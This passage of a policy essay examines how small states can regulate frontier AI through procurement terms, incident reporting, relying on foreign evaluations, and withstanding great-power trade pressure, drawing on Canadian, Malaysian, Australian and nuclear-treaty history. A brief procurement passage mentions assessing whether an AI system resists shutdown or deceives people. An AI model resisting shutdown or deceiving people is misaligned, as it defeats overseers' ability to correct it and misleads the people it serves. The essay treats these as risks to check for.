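| New Zealand, Australia and Canada | About $1.5 billion | Complies | Complies |
| EU | $9 billion | Complies | Complies |

The three countries reach $1.5 billion only if they ask for the same change. If each wanted a different change costing $1 billion, the developer would refuse all three. A common reporting form also helps. The Tongan market alone is not worth a $5 million reporting duty to the developer, but if Tonga accepted the report that the developer already sends to Australia, the duty might cost a few thousand dollars.

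New Zealand adds little to the coalition's bargaining power, because Australia and Canada are together worth about $1.4 billion to the developer and could obtain the model change without it. If the developer sold one version everywhere, New Zealand would probably get the safer model even without joining. Its reasons to join would be to help decide what the change should be and to gain some protection against getting the old version if the developer sold two.

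The $20 is an invented figure, and real profits per head would vary a good deal. Profits from New Zealand and Australia together would cover the billion in about 18 months if the developer had to pay it only once, but would never cover it if every new model needed the change again.

### What Meta did in Australia and Canada

Meta has twice blocked news on its platforms because a government wanted it to pay publishers, and the outcomes did not correspond to market size. In 2021 it removed news in Australia, then resumed talks and restored it after the government agreed to a compromise. The Australian government credits its law with more than thirty agreements between publishers and Google or Meta, worth over A$200 million, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Bans News Content in Canada Over New 'Online News Act'*.

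Canada has about 50% more people than Australia, yet it got less from Meta. After Parliament passed the Online News Act in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and publishers there were still shut out in November 2026 (CityNews' *Meta pauses change to terms of service after publishers voice concerns* (2026)). Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year instead. When local television stations complained that some news was still getting through, Meta's lawyer replied that the company was not an operator under the Act, so it had nothing to negotiate (CityNews' *Local TV stations ask regulator to force Meta to pay* (2026)).

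Meta avoided both paying and leaving Canada by dropping the one feature that the law covered, and it kept its Canadian users and advertisers. This did Meta little harm, because by 2023 people were spending more of their time on short videos. Social Media Today predicted at the time that the move would hurt publishers much more than Meta.

The example should therefore compare the cost of complying with a rule to the profit that depends on the regulated feature, not to the profit from the whole country. If only $2 million of the $106 million profit from New Zealand came from an AI model's voice mode, and a rule on voice cost $5 million to comply with, the developer would withdraw voice mode from New Zealand and keep the rest of its business there. Meta did something similar in Europe in 2024, when it held back its multimodal Llama models and blamed unpredictable regulation.

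If a small state's rule covers only some of a developer's models, the developer can avoid it by withdrawing those models from the country. The state can prevent this by applying the rule to every model the developer sells there. The developer could then avoid the rule only by withdrawing the whole product, so the government must be ready to lose it, even though its own hospitals may be using it by then.

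### What happened to Australia's under-16 law

Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 covers the whole service, so the platforms could not avoid it by dropping a feature. Since December 2025, ten platforms have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts or face a penalty of up to A$54.6 million, according to Outlook India's *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short as Most Teens Remain Online*. The largest platforms stayed and removed accounts, about 4.7 million in total in the first few months, according to Social Media Today's *70% of teens in Australia still access social media despite bans*.

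Children's habits changed much less. Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reported that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52 to 42 percent. But the regulator reported in July that more than eight in ten were still on social media in March, and that children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before the ban (The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*). Some platforms let children repeat an age check until they passed.

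A company that stays in a market can therefore comply only on paper, after weighing the cost of doing the job properly against the fine it expects. A platform that saw a one-in-four chance of the maximum penalty would expect to lose about A$14 million, and would have little financial reason to spend A$50 million on better checks. Parliament has since doubled the maximum, according to HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year*, raising the expected loss at the same odds to about A$27 million.

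Enforcement may be having some effect. Meta said on 6 December 2026 that it had removed 1,536,000 accounts since the law began (The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026)). HeadTopics reported that about half of those removals had come since July. Meta credits better AI detection, which the communications minister, Anika Wells, said the company should have had a year earlier. The government had announced its plan for larger fines in June, so the timing is consistent with pressure having worked, but doesn't prove it.

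The Australian law's record is more encouraging for AI rules than it may look, because a country of 28 million people made some of the world's largest companies do something costly that they had opposed. But Australia learned how far the companies fell short of the law by surveying families. A survey can't show whether a model can help somebody build a pathogen, so a rule on dangerous abilities needs skilled testers as well as fines.

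### A guideline that a small state could adopt

A small state that cannot order changes to a model can still set terms for its own purchases, collect reports and regulate the people who use AI. New Zealand's current guidance addresses some of these areas, but all of it is voluntary. The following five steps would go further without a new regulator.

**Step 1: government purchasing terms.** A ministry needs no new law to decide what it buys. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI makes suppliers fill in check sheets, with testing before release and again after a major update. In New South Wales, government agencies must use an assessment framework that asks whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it deceives people. A small state could ask each supplier for:

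- the exact version of the model and the results of the evaluations it has been through
- notice before a major update, and fresh results after it
- incident reports, on the terms in step 2
- a plan for keeping the service running, or getting the data out, if a foreign government cuts off access, as Washington did in June 2026

These terms bind only companies that want the contract, and a small government is a small customer, so it should ask for evidence that the supplier already produces for larger buyers. Terms that favour local suppliers would protect an industry but would not in themselves improve safety.

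**Step 2: incident reports.** Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four parts: who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due and what happens to those who do not send one. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions they found state both a deadline and a penalty. Two are European, and one covers Brazil's courts. In New Zealand, a clause with all four parts might read:

> The supplier must tell the National Cyber Security Centre within 72 hours of learning that its AI system has caused, or nearly caused, death, serious injury, major disruption to an essential service or serious damage to property. A supplier that fails to do so may lose its contract.

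The deadline is the one Brazil's courts use, and most of the listed harms are taken from the OECD's definition of a serious incident. The words "or nearly caused" go beyond any binding duty in the study, but near misses often give warning with the least harm. Existing channels would miss many of these cases. For example, a hospital must report a data breach, but dangerous advice from a model might trigger no reporting duty if no data leaked.

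Outside government contracts, reporting would have to be voluntary at first. India's guidelines propose an incident database with no threat of a penalty, which may bring in more reports. One office should read all the reports, because no body in the study is responsible for noticing when the same failure appears in a bank, a school and a clinic. That office could also pass serious cases to the European AI Office, which can demand information from developers and restrict a model in a much larger market.

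**Step 3: relying on other states' evaluations.** A country with no testers of its own can use another state's results if it can tell what they mean. Christoph proposes that every evaluation summary state the version tested, how much access the testers had, how they tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Canberra or Tokyo could then judge the work against its own standard without repeating the tests.

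A small state's guideline could name the institutes whose evaluations it accepts, starting with members of the international network of safety institutes, which include Australia, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It should also cover models that have not been evaluated. Public agencies might, for example, keep such models out of decisions about health, benefits or policing. Local testers could focus on what foreign institutes are likely to leave out, such as whether safeguards work in Samoan or te reo Māori.

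The weakness of this approach is that it relies on testers who themselves rely on developers for access. If a developer gives Britain's institute three days with a model, the summary New Zealand receives will have the same limits. If the summary states how much access the testers had, officials can at least see how little the result may show.

**Step 4: duties on users of AI.** The guideline could require each hospital, bank or employer that uses AI to name a person responsible for its systems, keep records of important decisions, tell people when AI has affected them, and stop using a system after an official warning. Financial supervisors are best placed to start. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates asks licensed firms to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is guidance, but a firm that ignores it risks losing its licence.

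Legal duties on AI users should cover only what a user can see. A rural clinic can check whether an AI system misreads its patients' scans, but it cannot find a hidden ability to write malicious code. If the law held the clinic responsible for that ability, the clinic would be liable for a risk that the developer created, and would probably give up useful software as a result.

The fifth step is to plan how advice could become law, since voluntary guidance tends to stay voluntary unless someone sets a date for reviewing it. The guideline could be advisory for a year, though the purchasing terms would bind suppliers by contract from the start. After that, supervisors would ask the firms they license to comply or explain why not. After two years, the government would publish how many suppliers had reported incidents and how many agencies had followed the rules on untested models. If the numbers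 were poor, ministers would bring a bill to Parliament to make the failing parts law.

Writing the test down in advance makes it harder for a later government to drop the matter quietly, though it could still do so openly. It also answers the complaint that when guidance works like law, officials can end up ruling without a vote. Parliament would decide which duties become compulsory, using two years of evidence.

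### What would settle the question

The clearest test of the Brussels Effect would be a European order to change a frontier model. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, including by restricting or recalling a model (The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic*). If a developer obeyed such an order by changing its model worldwide, the effect would hold where it matters most for safety. If it made the change only for Europeans, countries such as New Zealand would have to ask for it themselves. If it withdrew the model, or the Commission backed down under American pressure, Leicht's forecast would look much stronger.

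A safety institute could check at low cost whether a model refuses the same requests in New Zealand as in Europe. It could buy access to the model in Berlin and Auckland, send the same thousand test requests from both cities and compare the refusals. Consistently fewer refusals in Auckland would show that New Zealanders were getting weaker safeguards. Matching results would not prove that Europe's rules had changed the model in New Zealand, because the developer might have built it that way anyway. The institute would need to test before and after a European order to see whether the order had an effect.

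Australia's bill will be the better guide for smaller countries. At $20 a head, the Australian market is worth $560 million a year. In the example, that would cover testing and reports but not a billion-dollar change to the model. If developers accept independent evaluation there, New Zealand can ask for the same results at little extra cost. If they instead keep their newest models out of Australia, New Zealand, with a fifth of the population, can expect no better.

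Schwab and colleagues suggest repeating their survey after a year, when some of the pending bills may have passed. This would show whether more governments had imposed duties on developers. It would be better evidence of governments' power over developers if the researchers also recorded whether companies obeyed, which they could not observe the first time.

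## Whether pressure from larger powers changes smaller states' rules

A developer that dislikes a country's AI rule can leave the market, but its home government can also press the country to change the rule. Great-power pressure is a larger state's use of tariffs, threats, or conditions on aid, security or technology to change another state's policy. Leicht expects such pressure to defeat any foreign rule that seriously burdens American AI companies. Supporters of coalitions reply that smaller states have often refused larger ones and withstood the pressure.

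### How pressure could reach an AI guideline

Suppose New Zealand asked frontier developers for independent testing and incident reports. A larger power could respond in several ways:

| Form of pressure | How it could reach the guideline | Most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | Washington threatens a duty on beef unless ministers drop the testing requirement | States that sell most of their exports to one buyer |
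| Trade-deal clauses | An agreement signed for other reasons already rules the requirement out | States that signed to get a tariff cut |
| Security ties | An ally hints that it will share less intelligence or delay military equipment | Members of an alliance |
| Access to chips and models | A licence for processors stalls, or the newest models go only to favoured countries | States that are building data centres or rely on foreign models |
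| Aid | A donor pays for the drafting, or attaches conditions to a grant | Small, poor states |

A single threat can combine several kinds of pressure. In August 2025 President Trump wrote that countries with digital taxes or rules that discriminated against American technology companies would face extra tariffs and restrictions on American chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects a similar reaction if middle powers build AI capacity together, including stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security ties not to take part. Japan is exposed to such pressure because Noetra, a project to train Japanese models for robots and industry, plans to run on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which are subject to American export rules.

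A clause in a trade deal can stop a smaller state from adopting a rule even if no larger power makes a threat. A minister may drop a proposal because the ministry's lawyers advise that an existing agreement forbids it, and the public may never hear about it.

Aid matters most in the Pacific. *Conflicting Currents* (Sinclair, 2024) reports that the number of donors there rose from 31 in 2008 to 81 in 2021. Island governments can therefore turn to other donors, though the region's leaders complain that great-power rivalry has narrowed their choices. Influence is also not proportional to spending. China provides a fairly small share of the region's aid, yet the Pacific Islands Forum removed a reference to Taiwan from a communiqué at China's insistence. A donor is more likely to influence an AI guideline by paying for the first draft than by threatening to cut a grant, because most island governments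 have few officials who could write their own.

### Canada's concession and its refusal

Canada's digital services tax took 3 percent of the revenue that large companies earned from Canadian users through advertising, online marketplaces and similar services. It applied to revenue from 2022 onward, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June Trump broke off trade talks over the tax and said he would set a new tariff on Canada within a week. Two days later Canada announced that it would repeal the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada's parliamentary budget office had estimated that the tax would raise C$7.2 billion over five years.

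The concession did not produce a deal. A month later Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25 to 35 percent. Talks collapsed again in August 2026, and the United States imposed a 50 percent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods. This time Canada matched the tariffs, according to GZERO Media. Carney said the last-minute American demands included limits on Canada's ability to form new trade alliances.

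Repealing a tax costs a known sum, and a later government can bring the tax back. Limits on trade alliances, by contrast, would have left Canada more dependent on the United States, which already buys about three-quarters of its goods exports, and so easier to pressure the next time. Canada also had less reason to expect a reward for giving way in 2026, because it had given way in 2025 and then got higher tariffs.

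A testing rule for frontier models looks more like the tax. It falls mostly on American companies, few voters would notice its repeal, and ministers can tell themselves they will return to it later. What happened in 2025 is therefore a better guide than what happened in 2026 to whether a government like Canada's would defend such a rule.

### What Malaysia and Indonesia signed

In October 2025 Malaysia accepted many American terms on trade and technology. In return the United States cut its tariff on Malaysian goods from 24 to 19 percent, according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026), and charged no tariff on 1,711 products. Indonesia signed a similar agreement on 19 February 2026 and had its tariff cut from 32 to 19 percent, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Understanding the New U.S.–Indonesia Trade Agreement and What It Means for Businesses* (2026).

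Article 3.4 is the clause closest to AI safety in both The White House's *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) and the text in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026). It bars Malaysia and Indonesia from requiring Americans "to transfer or provide access to a particular technology", source code or other "proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there.

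If Malaysia let a developer sell a frontier model only after a public institute had tested it, the developer could argue that the institute was getting access to a particular technology. Malaysia could answer that testers only send the model requests, as customers do. That answer would be weaker if the testers wanted to study the model's internal workings or try it without its safeguards, which is often how they find dangerous abilities.

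Both texts let a regulator demand source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", for a specific investigation or inspection. That power would help after an accident but is poorly suited to routine testing, and it is unclear whether a model's weights count as source code. Article 3.4 also exempts government purchasing, so a ministry could still ask suppliers for test results and incident reports, as long as it did not discriminate against American ones.

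Malaysia kept some exceptions that Indonesia did not. It can require access to software for critical infrastructure, and it can require changes to source code so that software complies with Malaysian law. The second exception could be valuable for AI safety if it covers AI models, because a government could order a fix without seeing how the product works.

Both countries also promised not to adopt measures that "discriminate against U.S. digital services". A rule for every AI model above a computing threshold applies equally to all developers on paper, but in practice it would affect mostly American and Chinese ones. The Indonesian text bans digital services taxes that discriminate "in law or in fact". Its broader clause on digital services lacks those words, so Indonesia could argue that a neutrally worded AI rule is allowed, whichever developers it affects. The tax ban also appears in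 Cambodia's agreement and in a framework with Thailand, according to Bloomberg Government's *How Do US-Asia Trade Agreements Affect DSTs, FDDEI and VAT?* (2025).

Other clauses could hinder a coalition. Malaysia must "consult" Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests", and Indonesia must "communicate with" Washington. If either signs a bilateral free-trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardizes those interests, the United States may end its deal with Malaysia or Indonesia, respectively, and restore the higher tariff. Malaysia also agreed to align with all unilateral American export controls. If that promise had been in force in June 2026, when Washington applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Malaysia might have had to help keep the models from its own citizens.

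The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reports that the 1,711 exempt products were worth about $5.2 billion, or 12 percent of Malaysia's exports to the United States in 2024, which implies total exports of about $43 billion. If defiance had returned all of those exports to a 24 percent tariff, it would have added at most about $3.2 billion a year in duties, and less in practice because some goods have separate rates. Malaysia could hardly justify that cost for a testing rule when it could wait for Australia's or Britain's results.

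On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that both deals were based on. In March Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called his country's agreement "null and void". Later reports were less definite. In July he said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

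The deals did not protect either country from new American measures, and both texts leave the United States free to add tariffs. In March Washington opened investigations into excess factory capacity in several countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Business Today's *Tariff ruling triggers first exit* (2026). Ajay Srivastava, an Indian trade analyst quoted there, asked why governments should keep costly concessions if the pressure continues. The US ambassador to India, Sergio Gor, said Washington expected its partners to honour their agreements. By late November the administration was expected to propose new duties for each country, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump administration set to unveil new tariffs after excess industrial capacity probe* (2026).

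### China's measures against Australia

In April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. China's ambassador suggested that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. Over the following months China suspended imports from several abattoirs, put duties of 80.5 percent on barley and up to 218 percent on wine, and informally blocked coal, timber and lobsters.

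Beijing called the barley and wine duties ordinary anti-dumping measures and never published a formal demand. The clearest statement of what it wanted came in November 2020, when its embassy gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances. The list included the exclusion of the Chinese company Huawei from Australia's 5G network, laws against foreign interference and the call for an inquiry.

Australia repealed none of the laws on the list. A new Australian government adopted a softer tone and suspended the country's complaints at the World Trade Organization in return for reviews of the duties. China then lifted its measures in stages between early 2023 and the end of 2024.

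The cost was smaller than many had feared. In September 2021 the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, said that sales of the targeted goods to China had fallen by about A$5.4 billion in a year, while sales of the same goods to other countries had risen by A$4.4 billion. Australia sold barley to Saudi Arabia and coal to India instead. Winemakers did much worse, because no other country had as much demand for expensive Australian red wine. China never restricted iron ore, Australia's largest export, because its steel mills needed it.

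Australia withstood the pressure by finding other buyers for exports such as barley, but this would not help against a threat to withhold technology. Many countries import grain, whereas a hospital that loses access to an American frontier model has to find another supplier, and most of the alternatives are American or Chinese.

### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

In 1984 New Zealanders elected a Labour government that had promised to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons, so in early 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS Buchanan. The United States cut back intelligence sharing and stopped joint exercises. In August 1986 it suspended its obligation to defend New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty between the two countries and Australia.

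Parliament passed the nuclear-free law in June 1987, after New Zealand had lost the American security guarantee. Washington had little left to threaten apart from trade, and it did not impose trade sanctions. The National Party had opposed the ban but accepted it before winning the 1990 election, and no government has repealed it. No American warship visited New Zealand again until 2016. By then the United States had long since taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships, so neither side had to give way.

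In the same years, New Zealand gave more ground when its farm exports were at risk. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, killing a photographer, and a New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents to ten years in prison. France held up some New Zealand imports and could also obstruct New Zealand's butter sales in Europe. In a settlement that the UN Secretary-General arranged in 1986, New Zealand sent both agents to a French military base in the Pacific, where they were to stay for three years. France apologised, paid $7 million and agreed not to oppose the butter sales. Both agents were back in France within two years.

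New Zealand lost American military cooperation over its nuclear ban, which most voters could accept in a country far from any likely enemy. Losing the butter trade would have hurt farmers within months. An American threat over an AI guideline would therefore be harder to resist if it targeted beef exports than if it targeted military exercises. However, intelligence from the Five Eyes alliance now matters for AI safety, and without it Wellington might learn of the next encryption weakness no sooner than everyone else.

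### Pax Silica and the Call for Control

Pax Silica is an American-led group focused on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries, including Australia and Singapore, founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The founding declaration, which accompanies the Japanese foreign ministry's *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), covers investment screening and unfair trade practices but not how members should regulate AI at home. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent. Norway joined in May 2026, hoping its companies would gain better market access and technology, according to the Norwegian trade ministry's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026).

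A separate statement on "AI opportunity", which thirty-five governments signed in June 2026, bears more directly on domestic rules. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the governments say they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment". Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. But the joint statement does not rule out any particular regulation, and a government can describe almost any rule as good for growth.

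At least eight of the twenty countries that launched the Call for Control in September already belonged to Pax Silica: Australia, Finland, Germany, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. So did the EU. GZERO Media reported that Trump told the UN that week he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, but more countries signed the Call afterwards.

Signing a non-binding text is weak evidence of independence. Australia's November 2026 plan for binding duties on frontier developers is better evidence, because nearly all of those developers are American and Australia had helped found Pax Silica eleven months earlier. Among the other members, Finland applies the EU's AI Act, Norway is adopting it into national law, and Singapore relied on voluntary frameworks long before the group existed. The EU delayed part of the Act in 2026, but the Commission had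 proposed the delay a month before Pax Silica began. No member is publicly known to have weakened an AI rule because it joined.

Washington has considered asking for more. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement. According to CNA's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, which relayed the report, the draft said that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Officials were alarmed that Kazakhstan had also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which had grown from 29 to 38 members in a month, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send the letter.

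Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so its wording could also apply to a middle-power coalition with no link to Beijing. That wording would threaten what Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls selective alignment, in which a state sides with different powers on different subjects. Singapore, for example, works with Washington on chips and with Norway and Finland on safety. Tran argues that such states can also gain influence by certifying AI systems and translating between rival sets of rules, because the great powers cannot easily verify each other's claims. This works only if neither power insists that they side with it exclusively.

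### Direct pressure over AI rules

There are few public cases of a great power pressing a smaller state over AI safety rules specifically. The clearest involves the EU, which is not a small power. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission in Brussels had written to the European Commission to object to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission still published the code in July. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Nobody outside the talks can say whether the letter softened the wording.

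Britain's case is less clear. Sources in the governing Labour Party told The Guardian in February 2025 that ministers had delayed an AI bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Britain's AI Security Institute still has no statutory mandate. ECFR's *Capability club* says more broadly that Washington used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. If The Guardian's sources were right, the wish to stay close to Washington helped delay the bill without any public American threat.

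New Zealand's conditional invitation to the Pax Silica summit is weak evidence of pressure, because ministers had chosen their light-touch approach almost a year before the invitation arrived.

Australia, South Korea and Taiwan restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government devices in early 2025. China's foreign ministry accused governments of stretching the idea of national security, but China did not respond with anything like the barley duties. Those restrictions concerned data security, and there is no well-documented case of Beijing threatening a country over rules on dangerous AI abilities. China's official position, set out in a paper it took to the UN in July 2026, is that states should respect each other's "digital sovereignty". Such a threat would be hard to square with that position, but the 14 grievances suggest China might make one anyway.

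Many countries may have light rules because their governments fear Washington, or because most middle powers simply care more about innovation than regulation, an explanation ECFR supports with the examples of Japan and India. Both can be true of one government, and the public record rarely distinguishes between them. The record also overrepresents cases in which a state resisted, because open quarrels get more news coverage than bills that ministers quietly drop.

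### What helped states hold firm

Voter support mattered most in New Zealand, where even the party that had opposed the nuclear ban ended up keeping it. In Australia, the share of people who trusted China to act responsibly fell from 52 percent in 2018 to 16 percent in 2021, according to the Lowy Institute's annual poll, so giving in would have lost the government votes. Polls in New Zealand suggest that AI rules are popular in principle, but few people would choose a party based on whether it makes developers accept outside testers. A duty to report incidents is easier to defend after something like the Australian health portal breach, because voters can see whom it protects.

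Australia's exporters could find other buyers, while Canada's could not easily replace a neighbour that takes most of what they sell. Similarly, a government is harder to threaten if it has a second AI supplier and can move its hospitals from one model to another within weeks. This is another reason to put the continuity plan described earlier into purchasing contracts.

Joint action protected Australia's original demand for an inquiry. The EU led a resolution at the World Health Assembly in May 2020, well over 100 countries sponsored it, and China joined the consensus. China could punish Australia for speaking first, but it could hardly punish every sponsor. Joint action did much less to protect Australian barley, because no ally offered to share the losses. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers succeed more often on narrow issues.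 If she is right, a coalition should start with shared incident reports, which Washington has little reason to oppose.

Rules that apply equally to all firms are easier to defend in law. New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships covered every navy, and Australia's under-16 social media law covers the Chinese-owned TikTok as well as Meta. An AI rule with a computing threshold would likewise cover Chinese developers, which would make it harder to portray as an attack on America. But Canada dropped its digital services tax under American pressure even though the revenue thresholds applied to all companies. The tax fell mostly on American ones. In his August 2025 threat, Trump described digital taxes and digital market rules in general as designed to harm American technology.

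### What would settle the question of pressure

Australia's bill on frontier developers is the best upcoming test of whether foreign pressure changes a smaller state's rules. The government has announced six duties, which can be compared with the text it introduces and the law Parliament passes. If the government or Parliament drops independent evaluation after a tariff threat, a delay to military equipment or a complaint from the US Trade Representative, that would support Leicht's argument, but a cut after lobbying by Australian businesses would not.

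Researchers could learn more by comparing many rules than by studying one bill. Each spring the US Trade Representative publishes a list of foreign measures that it regards as barriers to trade. Researchers could record which AI rules appear on it and check two years later whether governments had weakened those rules more often than similar rules that were not listed. If states that sell more to the United States weakened their rules more often, pressure would be a likelier explanation than the governments' own preferences, unless trade with the United States also makes governments favour lighter rules.

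Neither test would detect rules that ministers abandoned before anyone saw a draft. Finding those would require official advice and diplomatic records, which governments often withhold for decades. New Zealand, however, published its briefing on Pax Silica, which shows that officials considered access to American models when they advised ministers to accept Washington's terms.

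## When small states have changed international rules

Changing the rules that other countries follow is harder than resisting pressure to change one's own. The case for giving every state a voice depends partly on small states being able to change those wider rules, because a seat that never affects the result has little value. Leicht thinks outsiders cannot change how the leading AI states behave. People who disagree often cite nuclear weapons and climate change, where small states are said to have changed how the great powers behaved. Whether these cases support their view depends on who proposed the rule, what the great powers did and what changed afterwards.

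### How small states get their way

The American political scientist Robert Keohane, in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), sorted states by what their leaders think they can achieve. A great power's leaders believe it can shape the international system alone. A middle power's leaders expect to have an effect only in a small group or through an international institution, and a small power's leaders do not expect to have an effect even then. By this definition, a country of three million people whose foreign minister sets out to change nuclear policy is not behaving like a small power.

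Later researchers studied when such ambition succeeds. Diana Panke found that small states do best where each state has one vote or decisions must be unanimous. They also do better if they start persuading early and volunteer to chair meetings. Larger states may accept a small state as chair because it seems less threatening, according to the International Peace Institute's *Small States and the Multilateral System* (2024). *Small State Foreign Policy* (Thorhallsson and Steinsson, 2017) uses the term "issue-specific power" for the power a small state can build on the one or two subjects that matter most to it.

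They also say that small states can offer little in return for a vote and have too few common interests to form natural blocs. Larger states may not trust them with secrets. In the early Cold War, the United States denied Iceland access to intelligence, saying that Iceland could not store it safely. A small state that asks for detailed results from tests of dangerous AI models could be refused too.

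*A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (Long, 2022) adds three questions about the great power: how far its present policy is from what the small state wants, how much its officials care about the subject, and whether they agree among themselves. The answers largely explain why Ireland failed in 1958 and succeeded in 1961.

### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons

Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, proposed in 1958 that countries with nuclear weapons should not hand them to others, and that countries without them should not make them. Only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then had the bomb, though France was close. The US State Department called the idea "potentially dangerous" and listed six reasons to oppose it, according to the Irish Independent's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. NATO was discussing sharing American nuclear weapons among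 its members, which Aiken's proposal might have prevented. In a telegram to the embassy in Paris, since published by the National Security Archive, American officials admitted that a General Assembly resolution would be only a recommendation, but they did not want even an implied moral commitment that could limit what the West did later.

Opposition politicians in Dublin also criticized Aiken. They argued that a "tiny country" should leave nuclear matters to the great powers and that he was turning friends into enemies, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor*. Leicht similarly warns about lost goodwill.

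In October 1958 Aiken withdrew his draft and asked for a vote on just one paragraph, which stated that more nuclear powers would endanger peace. It passed 37 to 0, with 44 abstentions, including Western-aligned countries. He raised the issue again every year, and in 1961 the new Kennedy administration was willing to work with him on a text that called for a permanent agreement.

In *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the Irish delegate Seán Ronan (1961) described how the resolution was drafted. The Irish showed their draft to American, British, French, Soviet and other diplomats before circulating it. To suit Moscow, they moved the mention of inspection from the main demands to the preamble, and to suit NATO, they avoided the question of allies that hosted American weapons. France still could not support the text and would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish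 persuaded the French to let it pass by acclamation instead. When El Salvador suggested a small improvement at the last minute, Aiken declined it because other delegations had already seen the wording.

In the same session, Sweden proposed a bolder resolution asking the Secretary-General to find out on what conditions countries would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or host anyone else's. The United States, Britain and France voted against it in committee, and New Zealand, which spoke in favour of the Irish draft, abstained. The Assembly passed the Swedish resolution by 58 votes to 10, but the Irish one became the basis of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiations, Ireland left the details to them, and in 1968 Aiken was the first minister to sign the treaty in Moscow.

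In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Ireland probably does not deserve all the credit for limiting their spread, since Moscow dreaded a West German bomb and China's first test in 1964 alarmed Washington. But before China's test made the matter urgent, Ireland had supplied a text that both superpowers could accept.

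The superpowers could accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) partly because it mostly restrained other countries. Australia's prime minister, for example, wanted to keep a "nuclear option", according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). Five powers kept their weapons and everyone else promised not to get any. In return, the five promised to negotiate on disarmament, but the other members have never been able to make them do it. The treaty's 2026 review was the third in a row to end without agreement, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* traces the failures to objections by the United States in 2015, Russia in 2022, and the United States and Iran in 2026.

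### The island states and 1.5°C

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a group of about forty island and low-lying coastal countries, campaigned to limit global warming to 1.5°C. In 2008 it commissioned scientists at Germany's Potsdam Institute to work out what 2°C of warming would do to its members. Tuvalu's former negotiator concluded that anything above 2°C would be disastrous for the country, according to Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. The European Union had favoured a 2°C limit since 1996, but by 2009 more than 100 vulnerable countries were calling for 1.5°C (Climate Analytics, 2015).

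At the 2009 Copenhagen climate talks, Tuvalu's demand for a 1.5°C limit on warming caused an uproar. The larger powers kept 2°C, but governments promised the islands that they would review the figure. This led to a formal review of the science from 2013 to 2015, as Climate Analytics' *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue* (2015) explains. A few months before the Paris conference, the experts reported that 2°C of warming would not keep everyone safe and that warming should stay well below it. The islands could then cite an official scientific review when they argued for a lower limit.

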